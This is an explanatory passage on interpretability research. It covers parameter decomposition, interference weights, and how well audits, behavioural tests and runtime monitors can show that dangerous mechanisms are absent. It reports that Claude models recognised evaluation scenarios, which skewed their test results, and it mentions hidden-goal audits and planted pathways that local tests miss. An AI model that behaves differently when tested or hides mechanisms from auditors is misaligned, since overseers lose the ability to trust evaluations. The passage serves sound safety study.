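Researchers who want a fuller account argue that local results don't generalize well enough. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) write that it is hard to edit a model precisely, or to predict how it will behave on inputs unlike those already studied, without an explanation in terms of its weights.

Parameter decomposition splits each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices, the same form as a ROME edit. Training adjusts these subcomponents so that each prediction depends on as few of them as possible and the others can be removed in any combination without changing the output.

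The words "in any combination" make this much stricter than the usual test of a circuit. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to the right answer's logit and another subtracts 5. Removing everything outside a circuit removes both, so the output doesn't change and the experimenter concludes that neither matters. Removing only one changes the logit by 5, so Braun and colleagues count both as important. Because they can't try every combination, they use an optimizer to search for the most damaging one.

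Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Of 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 were ever important, and a typical prediction needed 205. Many had a recognisable role. In the attention layers, most subcomponents were spread over several heads, which suggests that removing one head may damage parts of several computations instead of isolating one. In a proof of concept, they also used their understanding of the subcomponents to change how the model predicts emoticons. Nanda and colleagues want to judge ambitious reverse-engineering by practical results of this kind.

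The account is far from complete. Keeping only the important subcomponents raised the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff for importance. An ordinary model reaches that loss after 8–12% of its training. Removing certain combinations of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents also did damage, which Braun and colleagues measured by KL divergence (0 means two sets of predictions are identical). The divergence was 0.83 when an optimizer had 20 steps to find a harmful combination, and it rose to 40 when the optimizer had 320 steps. They argue that a faithful account need not withstand every such attack, but nobody knows how much resistance is enough.

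In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Anthropic researchers Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied a different obstacle, which appears when someone tries to read a model's computation directly from its weights. Suppose that a token writes the vector (1, 0) to a two-dimensional residual stream, and that two possible outputs read the stream along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The token raises the first output's logit by 0.6 and the second's by 0.8. These connection strengths are called virtual weights because the model doesn't store them as separate numbers. When thousands of tokens and outputs share a few hundred dimensions, many large virtual weights arise by accident from the crowding. The researchers consider these accidental connections a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to explaining the whole model.

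In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for these weights in a trained one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. The model's largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to an output made "utions" more likely. In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so whenever this weight affected a prediction, it made the prediction worse. It did little harm because other parts of the model usually outweighed it.

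The tiny model has about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the 70% with the least effect on its predictions raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, 17 times as many numbers as the original model contains. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1%, the model performed much worse. They estimate that tens of percent of the virtual weights improve the predictions at least slightly, so a better way of choosing which to remove would not solve the problem. They hope to find different units in which the same computation needs fewer connections. Their most accurate measurements also take too much computation to extend easily to the largest models.

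Both groups decide which parts matter by intervening on them. Braun and colleagues train their subcomponents by ablation, and Turner and colleagues call a weight helpful if the loss rises when they remove it. The dispute is therefore more about how much of the model local tests must cover than about whether to use them. The larger of the two models has 67 million parameters, while GLM-4.5-Air, one of the models in the experiments on factual recall, has about 1,600 times as many.

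### Repairing a fault or confirming a suspicion

How much of a network researchers need to explain depends on what they want to show. If they want to repair a known fault, they can measure whether the fault is gone and what else has changed. Astra's edit to Qwen stopped most of the endless loops, which was useful whether or not the looping began in the edited layers. A fuller account could help predict side effects that nobody thought to test for, but researchers don't need one to show that the repair works on ordinary inputs.

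Suppose that every training example contains a misleading cue that the developer can't remove. In a project that Nanda and colleagues supervised, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang found directions in the activations that represent the unwanted concept and ablated them during fine-tuning, so that the model would not learn to rely on it. They could judge the result by testing the finished model, without explaining how it would otherwise have used the cue.

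Auditing a suspected behaviour requires more care, because there may be no agreed right answer to measure against. But to report a positive finding, researchers need only enough evidence to support that specific claim. To show that Sonnet 4.5's test scores depended on recognising tests, Anthropic had to find one intervention that changed the scores and rule out the obvious alternative explanations, but it didn't have to explain the model's other directions. Incident investigations are similar, because researchers want to know why a model acted as it did on one occasion.

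A failed search is much weaker evidence. The suspected behaviour may depend on components that can replace each other, on a direction that tests of single neurons miss, or on prompts that nobody tried. Exercises with a planted answer can show how often auditors succeed, but they may be too easy. In the exercise with the hidden goal, the auditors had access to some obviously suspicious training documents. Nanda and colleagues note that some successful solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search, which might not work on a real model.

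### Showing that a dangerous mechanism is absent

Showing that a model contains no dangerous mechanism is harder still, because the claim covers every component and every input. Testing behaviour can only limit how often failures occur. If a model fails with probability p on each of n independent tests, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

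p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all 3,000 tests pass, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is p = 0.000998, or about 0.1%. If the true rate were that high or higher, 3,000 tests in a row would pass less than 5% of the time. For n tests, the limit is approximately 3/n. The 100 invented scenarios that Sonnet 4.5 passed would therefore put the limit at only about 3%, even if the model had not recognised them as tests.

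A failure rate of 0.1% may still be too high. A model that handles a million requests a day could fail a thousand times a day without contradicting the result. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison, Anthropic said it didn't report full results from one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often said that it was being tested and the set consisted of many similar variants of three core scenarios. If a model always passes or fails all the variants of a scenario together, 3,000 prompts based on three scenarios amount to three tests, and passing them all gives an upper limit of 63% rather than 0.1%.

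Even with independent tests, the limit on the failure rate applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. If 1% of real requests are of a kind that the tests never include, and the model fails on all of them, its real failure rate is at least 1%, but it can still pass every test. A model that recognises tests creates the same problem, because the tests then never include inputs that it treats as real requests. Repeating the tests with this recognition suppressed would help to reveal failures, but if none appeared, the limit would apply to the altered model, not to the one in use.

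Local tests of components can also miss pathways that the test inputs don't activate. Liu and Chen's planted pathways had no effect on any of their test prompts, so removing them during those tests would have changed nothing. The strongest reason to want a complete account of the weights is that it could in principle expose such a pathway before any input activates it.

Current methods can't provide that assurance, even for tiny models. Keeping only the important subcomponents of the four-layer model left a noticeable loss unexplained, and a rare behaviour could depend on the subcomponents left out. Turner and colleagues averaged each virtual weight's effect over about 537 million tokens of training text, so a weight that matters only on inputs absent from that text would score close to zero and be among the first removed. In a 2025 interview with Wiblin, Nanda saw no realistic way to understand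 enough of a model to give the robust guarantees some people want.

A monitor that checks a model while it runs only has to detect a mechanism when that mechanism becomes active, so researchers don't need to prove that the mechanism is absent. Lindsey's team now prioritises this use, among others. If a monitor catches all of 3,000 independent test cases, researchers can conclude that it misses fewer than about 0.1% of similar cases, but not that it would catch a kind of misbehaviour nobody has seen yet.
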